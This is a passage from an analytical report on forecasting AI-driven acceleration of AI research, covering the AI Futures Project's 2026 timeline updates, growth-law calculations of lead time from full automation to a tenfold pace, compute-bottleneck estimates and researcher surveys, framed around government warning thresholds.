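Kokotajlo largely agreed with Lifland about takeoff and also moved some probability towards faster outcomes. He trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on arrival dates, and didn't expect the following year to bring much evidence about takeoff.

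### Earlier milestones, shorter lead times

In the new model, takeoff tends to be faster when the milestones come sooner. In 17% of all runs, doublings speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast. Among runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the share is 35%.

One reason is that some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after the milestone. If AI labour greatly speeds up research, the superhuman coder arrives sooner and the stages after it are shorter. The AI Futures Project also assumed in advance that fast improvement in coding would tend to go with fast improvement in taste. The correlation is therefore partly built in, and the simulation isn't independent evidence for it.

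Kokotajlo doubted that the correlation was real, because a late takeoff might be extremely fast. If the milestones came late, companies would by then have vast amounts of computing power. They would also have crossed the threshold with methods that used this power inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement.

In Davidson's earlier model, the warning period was also shorter when complete automation came sooner, partly because the remaining gap was then smaller. But his interval ends at complete automation, and much of the takeoff in the AI Futures Project's model comes afterwards. Both arguments could therefore be right, since early arrival could shorten the period before complete automation and a large stock of computing power could shorten the takeoff after it.

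When a milestone arrives ahead of schedule, a government has had less time to prepare and, if the correlation holds, should also expect a shorter gap before the endpoint. In that case, it should plan with the lead time from runs where the milestone arrives about when it actually did. The average across all runs would be misleading, since the milestone arrives much later in many of them.

### The 2026 updates

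The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates repeatedly during 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo (2026), who wrote the update, explained that coding agents had improved faster than the two men expected. They shortened their estimates of how long METR's measure takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate, and he reduced this to one year. In August, the project added evidence from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their staff, but its dates became only slightly earlier.

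A much larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. They now also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

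Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a METR report published five days earlier. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland's group concluded that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times faster. This acceleration came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Less than a year before, the project had moved its median forecast for the superhuman coder years further into the future.

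The 1.7 covers all AI progress, including gains from more computing power, whereas the progress multiplier Kokotajlo and Lifland defined in 2025 covers only software. They assumed then that software supplied about half of all progress. If so, software would have to be improving about 2.4 times faster (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7), which is still about half of the 5 they expected from a superhuman coder.

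Lifland and colleagues then kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. The date became later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because this implies that the acceleration had been growing more slowly. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and other simple methods gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028.

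These results depend heavily on one report whose central evidence outsiders cannot inspect. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's lower figure of 1.3 would mean a far smaller departure from the past than its central estimate.

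The existing model also fitted the new estimate badly. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, it had given less than a 4% chance that progress in November 2026 would be at least 1.7 times faster. If METR is right, the model was seriously wrong about the early stages of acceleration, and its account of the later stages may be unreliable even in the few runs that match. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that their hurried post might contain modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

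The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than merely possible. He also thought forecasters should have updated months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. If so, part of the detection lag came from unwillingness to believe companies' claims until an outside group had checked them.

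A threshold tied to an event holds up better under such changes than one tied to a date. Within twelve months, the forecasters moved their estimates of when coding would be automated by years in both directions. A law that takes effect when the automated coder arrives would not need amending each time, but it would still need enough lead time after that event. If the hypothetical government had accepted the November update the day it appeared and then taken its usual nine months to respond, its measure would take effect in August 2027, between the July and September dates that the taste extrapolation gives for full automation.

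## The software feedback equations: from full automation to tenfold speed

The AI 2027 forecast and its successor depend on judgments about how much human research separates one milestone from the next. Other researchers start from an equation that economists use for technological progress and estimate its constants from the history of AI research. Their calculations begin at full automation and follow AI systems as they improve their own software. One of these calculations produced the 17 months that Chan and colleagues give for the time from full automation to a tenfold pace, and more than half of that time passes before the pace doubles.

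### How the loop fizzles or explodes

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the loop with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. The next doubling is harder. If it takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling then takes 50% longer than the last, and progress fizzles out.

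Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, because the workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find. The doubling times (2 + 1.5 + 1.125 and so on) add up to eight months, by which point the software would have doubled infinitely many times. No real software could do that, so the example must break down before then.

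At the boundary, each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last. The larger workforce cancels out the extra difficulty, so every doubling takes two months.

### The growth law

The general version, which Chan and colleagues take from the economics of innovation, is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how much it improves per unit of time, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling research labour doubles the speed of progress. If λ is less than 1, the speed less than doubles because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find.

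Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, or the pace of progress:

pace = E^λ ÷ A^β

After full automation, E depends on the software instead of on hiring. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the company can run twice as many on the same chips. Research labour E is then proportional to software quality A, so E = kA for some constant k.

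The step is less certain for improvements in training, which give the company a more capable AI instead of more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that these gains also raise the effective number of researchers proportionally, but call this assumption potentially questionable. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that the equation describes a labour explosion, in which AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter. He considers it something of a lower bound, because a company could also use its AI workforce to build smarter researchers.

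Replacing E with kA gives:

pace = constant × A^(λ−β)

The pace therefore rises as the software improves if r = λ/β is greater than 1. When research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, r is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the years when people still did the research.

### Seventeen months to tenfold speed

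Chan and colleagues averaged results from three areas of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. Reaching ten times the starting pace requires about 8.5 doublings, which they rounded up to nine.

They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how quickly software improvements alone double the efficiency of AI training. The nine doublings then take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months:

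4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At the end, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

A continuous version of the calculation gives the time left at any stage. Let m be the pace as a multiple of the starting pace. When m doubles, software improves twice as fast, and each improvement also adds twice as much to m. The rise in m is therefore proportional to m squared, which means that 1/m falls by the same amount every month. The time from pace m1 to pace m2 is:

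time = T × (1/m1 − 1/m2)

The constant T follows from the first doubling, which takes 4.5 months and raises the pace from 1 to 1.31. This gives T = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 1/1.31), or about 19 months.

| Pace (multiple of today's) | Months since full automation | Months left until tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 17.1 |
| 1.5 | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 15.2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 0 |

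The pace doubles after 9.5 months, leaving 7.6 months before it reaches ten times today's pace. An official who then waited for two more doublings of software quality to confirm the measurement would wait another four months and have less than four left. Going from five times today's pace to ten takes less than two months.

The starting pace is slightly ambiguous. If 4.5 months is how long a doubling would take without acceleration, T is closer to 17 months and every interval in the table shrinks by about an eighth, but the proportions stay the same.

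### Uncertainty about r

The three estimates behind the 17 months come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares growth in software efficiency with growth in published papers, used as a stand-in for research effort. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 and are highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, with the lower end just above the threshold. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data for those fields are compatible with progress that fades.

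Earlier estimates vary about as much. Eth and Davidson relied mainly on a figure of 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, from an analysis by Epoch AI. The method comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which also covers computer chess and other kinds of software. Eth and Davidson report central values of 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Their own best guess for AI was about 1 to 4, because they thought efficiency data missed some capability gains.

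Knowing r precisely would not be enough to determine the lead time, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. The average λ of 1.40 is hard to accept because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord notes that λ is at most 1 in the standard theory. In later work with Houlden, Davidson used 0.6. The next table repeats the 17-month calculation with both values, keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months.

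| r | Months to tenfold pace if λ = 1.40 | Months to tenfold pace if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | never | never |
| 1.07 | 66 | 151 |
| 1.2 | 27 | 60 |
| 1.39 (the average used above) | 17 | 37 |
| 1.9 | 11 | 23 |
| 3.2 | 8 | 16 |

At the average r, the lower λ more than doubles the lead time, from 17 months to 37. Across the interval for language models, the raw lead time could be from eight months to over 12 years. Seventeen months is therefore one plausible case, and is towards the fast end if λ is below 1.

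Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the true r could be lower than the estimates. The data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some apparent software gains may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips would find fewer improvements of this kind. Compute bottlenecks alone could even bring r below 1. Ho and Whitfill make a rough adjustment for them that divides all their estimates by three, which puts every estimate below 1. The evidence remains mixed, even after Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied company data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*.

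Other omissions suggest a higher r. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for AI agents. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to more researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest that mediocre researchers, however many there are, may be unable to replace one genius. If so, gains in capability would speed up research more than the equation predicts.

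Errors in counting research effort could bias r in either direction. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique from computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the work that produced it. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic research would raise r, because academia has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies. The same progress would then have come from a smaller increase in effort. They also had to assume that the growth rate of software progress was constant, because they had only an average.

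A deeper problem is that economists developed the equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, whereas after full automation it could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that an infinite number of excellent AI researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, even though they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

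### An immediate jump in speed

The 17-month calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate speedup from full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that the AI workforce would be thousands of times larger than a company's present research staff, but their equation gives an implausibly large speedup for a workforce of that size. With λ at 1.40, a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress about 16,000 times faster.

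Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, treats the initial jump as a separate quantity. They imagine a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. This increases research labour 900-fold, but the company's stock of chips stays the same.

Their simple economic model suggests that this would make software progress about 15 times faster. Having thirty times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only 2.8, because they duplicate work and share the same computing power. Faster thinking multiplies that by 5.5. Surveys of a few AI researchers pointed to speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems would probably have made the easiest discoveries before full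 automation.

If full automation immediately doubles the pace of progress, the previous formula gives a lead time of 7.6 months until progress is ten times as fast as today. A fourfold jump leaves less than three months, an eightfold jump leaves about two weeks, and a jump of tenfold or more leaves no lead time. Davidson and Houlden assumed a log-uniform distribution over their range of jump sizes, which implies about a 42% chance that the jump is tenfold or more.

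These figures use the strong feedback from the 17-month calculation. Feedback is much weaker in Davidson and Houlden's median case, where r is 1.2 and doubling parallel research labour raises the pace by only about 23%. Each doubling of software quality initially takes 3% less time than the one before. Progress might therefore take months to rise from eight to ten times its old pace, and a forecast of the time to tenfold speed would show a comfortable lead time. That lead time would be of little use to a government, because progress would have been eight times as fast from the first day.

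Davidson and Houlden reached their median r of 1.2 by adjusting the 1.4 estimated for computer vision. They doubled it because better training also makes AI researchers more capable, then raised it to about 4 to account for improvements made after training. They cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer benefit from trying new methods on ever larger hardware. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 to allow for discoveries getting harder before full automation arrives. Without the initial doubling, the same steps would put r below 1. Their full range is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a roughly 60% chance that progress speeds up further after the jump.

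### How far the acceleration could go

The growth law has no upper limit, so Davidson and Houlden added one. They guessed that training the first fully automated researchers would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the figure between 100 and 1 million times.

Davidson and Houlden added another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for learning more efficiently than people do. An AI could study better material, for example, and wouldn't have to work within the physical limits of a brain. This brings the total to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the total equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. They describe this estimate as especially uncertain and partly guesswork.

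In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling and reaches zero there. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. If the ceiling is 11 years' worth of progress away, the median distance, the acceleration would end after less than two years' worth of progress, although progress would still be fast for some time.

The results are measured in years of overall AI progress. Software and computing power have recently contributed about equally to that progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone would require six years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that at least three years of overall progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten would. They also estimated a 20% chance that events would move faster than in the median AI 2027 forecast.

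The tenfold pace in the 17-month calculation applies to software alone. A year at that pace would produce five years of overall progress by this measure, which falls between the two results. Ten years of overall progress in one year would require software to improve 20 times as fast as it does now.

The initial jump in speed appears to account for most of the 60% chance of making three years of progress in one. That much progress requires software to average six times its recent pace, and the chance of an initial jump of at least sixfold is also about 60%. Making ten years of progress in one is harder because it also requires the limit on improvement to be far off. In the median case, ten years of progress would use up almost all the room for improvement.

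A large jump could also produce a very fast year when r is below 1. In one example from Eth and Davidson, software initially doubles every three days and r is 0.9. The first year brings about five years' worth of progress at today's pace, the second about one and a half, and the third about one. The feedback loop weakens over time, but officials would still have to cope with the rapid progress of the first year.

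### Retraining and a gradual build-up

Both calculations assume that every improvement in software immediately improves the AI workforce. In the 17-month calculation, the last four doublings take about three months in total, roughly as long as one training run for a leading model. A company that had to train a new model to benefit from an improvement could not keep up with this schedule.

Ord calls the time needed for one trip round the loop the "generation time". He shows that if it cannot fall below some minimum, progress can still grow faster than exponentially but can never approach infinity at a fixed date. The delay affects the lead time well before any such date. If a company could upgrade its AI workforce only once every three months, the same 8.5 doublings of software quality would take about 27 months rather than 17, using the same constants.

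A company could avoid some of this delay by using part of its software gains to shorten training. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. Each doubling of the pace then requires one extra doubling of software quality. With this rule, the 17-month calculation gives about 23 months. The rule makes little difference to Davidson and Houlden's own results, partly because the acceleration in their simulation was weaker to begin with. It also softens any slowdown, since a company can lengthen training runs again as progress slows.

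| Version of the simulation | At least 3 years of progress in one year | At least 10 years in one year | At least 3 years in four months | At least 10 years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With a gradual build-up | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

The third version replaces the sudden jump with a gradual increase. AI initially makes software progress 10% faster, and this boost grows over five years to the size of the original jump. Extreme outcomes become more likely, even though the path is smoother. Davidson and Houlden attribute this to their changes to other inputs. They raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the ceiling further away because the simulation now starts earlier, before AI has made the easier discoveries.

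A gradual build-up would give a government much more warning. If progress eventually sped up to eight times the old pace, it would pass twice the old pace after about eight months, more than four years before it peaked. With a sudden jump, it would reach both speeds on the same day. But the five-year build-up is based on an assumption about how long computing power can keep growing quickly, so the simulation provides no evidence that the warning would last that long.

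### What happens before full automation

Neither the 17-month calculation nor Davidson and Houlden's main simulation includes growth in computing power after full automation, which would speed up progress. They also leave out pauses for safety testing or legal review, which would slow it down. For a government choosing a warning threshold, the most important omission is the period before full automation, when AI does some of the research and people do the rest.

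That period gives extra warning, but it could also shorten the 17 months. If partial automation had already doubled the pace of software progress by the time AI took over the remaining research, the formula would give 7.6 months from then until tenfold speed.

The lead time from full automation could even be negative. In the AI 2027 forecast, the progress multiplier is 5 when AI takes over coding and 25 at full automation. Suppose it rises by the same proportion in each of the four research years between the two milestones. It then reaches 10 after about 1.7 research years, which take about three calendar months. The remaining 2.3 research years go faster because the multiplier is higher, so progress would pass the tenfold pace just under two months before full automation. A government that used full automation as its warning threshold would start to respond after progress was already ten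 times faster.

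## The 2026 estimates of whether the feedback loop sustains itself

A milestone has a lead time only if an acceleration follows it. The software calculations gave lead times from eight months to over 12 years, but all of them assumed that progress keeps speeding up once AI does the research. If progress fades instead, a government that starts a countdown at full automation will restrict research to prepare for an acceleration that never happens. The most detailed attempt to test that assumption with current data, published in September 2026, found that the feedback loop probably cannot sustain itself yet, though a plausible change to one input reverses the result.

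### A threshold of 15% per point

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines *self-sustaining acceleration* as a state in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. Full automation doesn't guarantee this state, and it could begin while people still do some of the work, since the definition only rules out growth in their number.

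In the loop, better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves the software. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these three links. Each gain leads to a larger one if that product is above 1, and the gains shrink if it is below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They had usable figures for two of the links:

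| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort to software efficiency | Both have roughly tripled each year | 1 |
| Software efficiency to capability | Index scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training computation | 6.5 |
| Capability to research effort | Almost none | Unknown |

They therefore calculated how strong the unknown link would have to be to keep the loop going. A 1% gain in software efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points, so a rise of 0.065 points must add at least 1% to research effort, or about 15% per full point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

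The best available evidence suggests a smaller gain. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Meeting the threshold over the whole period would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their productivity, so the true gain may be less than fourfold.

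The comparison is loose because the engineers were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and because faster engineering is only part of faster research. The average could also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, and the loop would already have crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

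A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, its strength is about 0.6, so each software gain leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. Together with the original gain, these add up to 2.5 times the original. If staff and computing power kept growing as before, software progress would gradually rise toward 2.5 times its pace without AI help and level off there. The doubled pace of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop that cannot sustain itself. A loop of strength 0.9 would raise progress to ten times the unaided pace, but only after a long time.

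### Inputs that could reverse the result

The 15% threshold depends on how quickly software and research effort have grown. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency, but they also list a tenfold estimate for all stages of training combined. The first row below is theirs, and the others use the same formula with different growth rates.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per index point |
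|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

If software gains were tenfold, the estimated 9% is already above the threshold. If research effort grew faster, the estimate is further below the threshold. Research effort may well have grown faster recently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. The effect on total research effort depends on how much of their research budgets companies spend on running AI systems, and there is almost no public data on that spending.

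That spending could also help measure the unknown link. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the link by multiplying AI labour's share of research spending by 0.15 to 0.3, a factor for how much a capability gain is worth compared with running more copies. Reaching 15% per point would require a company to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. The factor comes from two older studies of different tasks, and the method assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently. Even so, an auditor could check a budget share more easily than a claim about productivity.

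Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies how much computation they used for models trained since 2024, how they split spending among staff, data and experiments, and what share of technical advances AI produced. Ideally, a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power for experiments, then compare their progress. The trial would cost less if it used AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

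Even good data might show only a temporary spurt. Suppose two processes each use half the computation in a training run, and AI eliminates almost all the computation one of them needs. The total falls by about half, but further work on that process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues point to a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to make a small language model train faster. Human contributors estimated that their labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents' improvements cost less at first, but almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence of how newer systems would perform.

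Reinvested revenue could sustain an acceleration even if software improvements alone could not. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which in turn produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of the 15% calculation because it works more slowly.

### Two ways to count experiments

The unknown link could also weaken after full automation if AI researchers ran out of computing power for experiments. If they could compensate by designing experiments more carefully, labour and computing power would be *substitutes*. If every idea needed a large test, the two would be *complements*, and additional researchers would soon be waiting for the same chips.

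Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, labour can keep replacing computing power, but if it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weight on the two inputs, unlimited AI labour would only double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from what companies bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so if the two are close substitutes, companies should have bought far more computing power per researcher. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

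When Whitfill and Wu measured raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. They then measured computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. If a company's research chips and its training runs both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that no amount of extra labour can make up for a lack of experiments.

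An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper while a leading training run grows to use a hundred times as much of it, so a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much. Over the same years, companies shift spending from wages to computing power. If we measure computing power in raw units, this looks like substitution, because companies buy more of it as it gets cheaper. But if we measure it in full-sized experiments, they spend more on it as the price rises, which suggests they can't do without it.

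If the version based on experiments is right, a software intelligence explosion is very unlikely, because better algorithms make the experiments and the leading training runs more efficient by the same factor and so would not relieve the shortage. If the version based on raw computing power is right, the outcome depends on r, the returns to research effort.

The data are too poor to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, and the second estimate depends on that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs took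 10%. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but any change in it over the decade could distort both results. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from sources such as job advertisements.

More purchasing data of the same kind would not show whether small experiments can predict what works at full size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments and might learn to do it better. If AI could get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, a company could run ten times as many. Cunningham and colleagues add that today's algorithms may suit large training runs because companies developed them while computing power was growing quickly. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for algorithms that work well in small runs.

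*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer paper, also leaves the question open. Its model covers the computing power used to run AI researchers but deliberately excludes the computing power they need for experiments and training.

### The time between research rounds

A company with plenty of chips would still have to wait for each round of improvement to finish. According to Ord, an AI can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, while better methods for the main training run take months, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. The fastest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to stop producing gains unless the slower parts improve too.

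If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, a three-month round improves it about 1.6-fold. For progress to be ten times faster, each round would have to take about nine days for the same gain, or improve the software about a hundredfold in three months.

Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up while rounds get shorter, continue at a high but steady rate once they cannot shrink any further, and finally level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI made research ten times faster with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

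He also doubts that measurements taken partway through could show how an explosion will end. If a measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it might seem to be heading for infinity. If that pattern continued indefinitely, the measure would grow extremely fast but never become infinite. The outcome can depend on small differences that noisy measurements would miss.

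This is less of a problem for a government, because its endpoint is a tenfold pace, not infinity. But it does limit the 15% test. Crossing the threshold would show that acceleration had become self-sustaining at that moment, but not whether it would last long enough to reach the tenfold pace. Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long their rounds take, particularly for the main training run and for later reinforcement learning. If those times were falling quickly, officials would have evidence that this limit was weakening.

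### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett question whether AI research deserves so much attention. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will produce most of its economic benefit by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Research has historically accounted for only about a fifth of growth in labour productivity. They also think a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks, because it requires acting independently, handling images and other kinds of information, and keeping track of a long project. By the time AI can do all of that, it could do most other jobs.

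If they are right, by the time AI took over AI research, or soon after, it would also have taken over much other work. Officials could therefore look for warning signs in the wider economy, where they already collect data.

Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect AI research to be automated first. The work is mostly digital, often has clear measures of success, and offers a large competitive advantage to whoever automates it. AI companies also have unmatched data on how their own researchers work. Even if research is a small part of AI's economic value, it could determine how fast AI improves. An acceleration inside a few companies would matter to a government before it showed up in productivity figures.

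Erdil takes a stronger position in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, where he and Tamay Besiroglu call an intelligence explosion implausible and put their timelines at 2045 or later. They still expect explosive economic growth, with the economy doubling every year or two. They co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in broad automation. On their view, governments have decades before they must deal with the most rapid change.

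### Why new data may not settle the dispute

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress that would level off before AI matched human performance in some important areas.

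The report describes four ways automation might proceed. In an *explosion*, AI takes over more and more of the research and removes each bottleneck as it appears. In a *fizzle*, automation continues but produces too little progress to keep the feedback loop going. Under *Amdahl's law*, the tasks that AI cannot do hold back the whole process. In the *expanding pie*, people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so they remain essential even if progress is very fast.

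Each side could explain away evidence against its view. When AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that AI would soon catch up. When AI took over more research tasks, people who expected slow progress could reply that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check. Toner and colleagues concluded that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Participants still broadly agreed that one was possible and that preparation should start now.

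Tests of bottlenecks could be more informative than further reports of how much code AI writes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance of an intelligence explosion, and they expect AI to take over all coding with 90% probability if an explosion is coming and 75% if not. Seeing AI take over all coding should raise their estimate only to 34%. Now suppose a company trial finds that extra AI labour achieves nothing without more chips, a result officials had given a 10% probability if an explosion was coming and 60% if not. Their estimate should then fall from 30% to about 7%.

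Such tests would have to come early. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering and running experiments up to generating ideas and setting strategy. They warn that data on the highest-level tasks may be scarce until shortly before full automation.

Opinion among researchers also depends on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

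Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, which they often expected to be harder to automate. Eleven raised computing power as a possible limit. Participants were also divided over "red lines" that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments once AI crossed them. One former company researcher worried that these lines would be set too early and hold back useful work, or too late to be of any use.

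These numbers aren't representative of AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found many participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through earlier participants' recommendations. The split between companies and universities has several possible explanations. Company staff see new systems first, but people who already expect rapid progress may be more likely to join these companies. The companies also have a financial reason to exaggerate. Several academics described a professional culture that rewards scepticism and makes talking about an intelligence explosion risky for a career.

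### Lead time under each position

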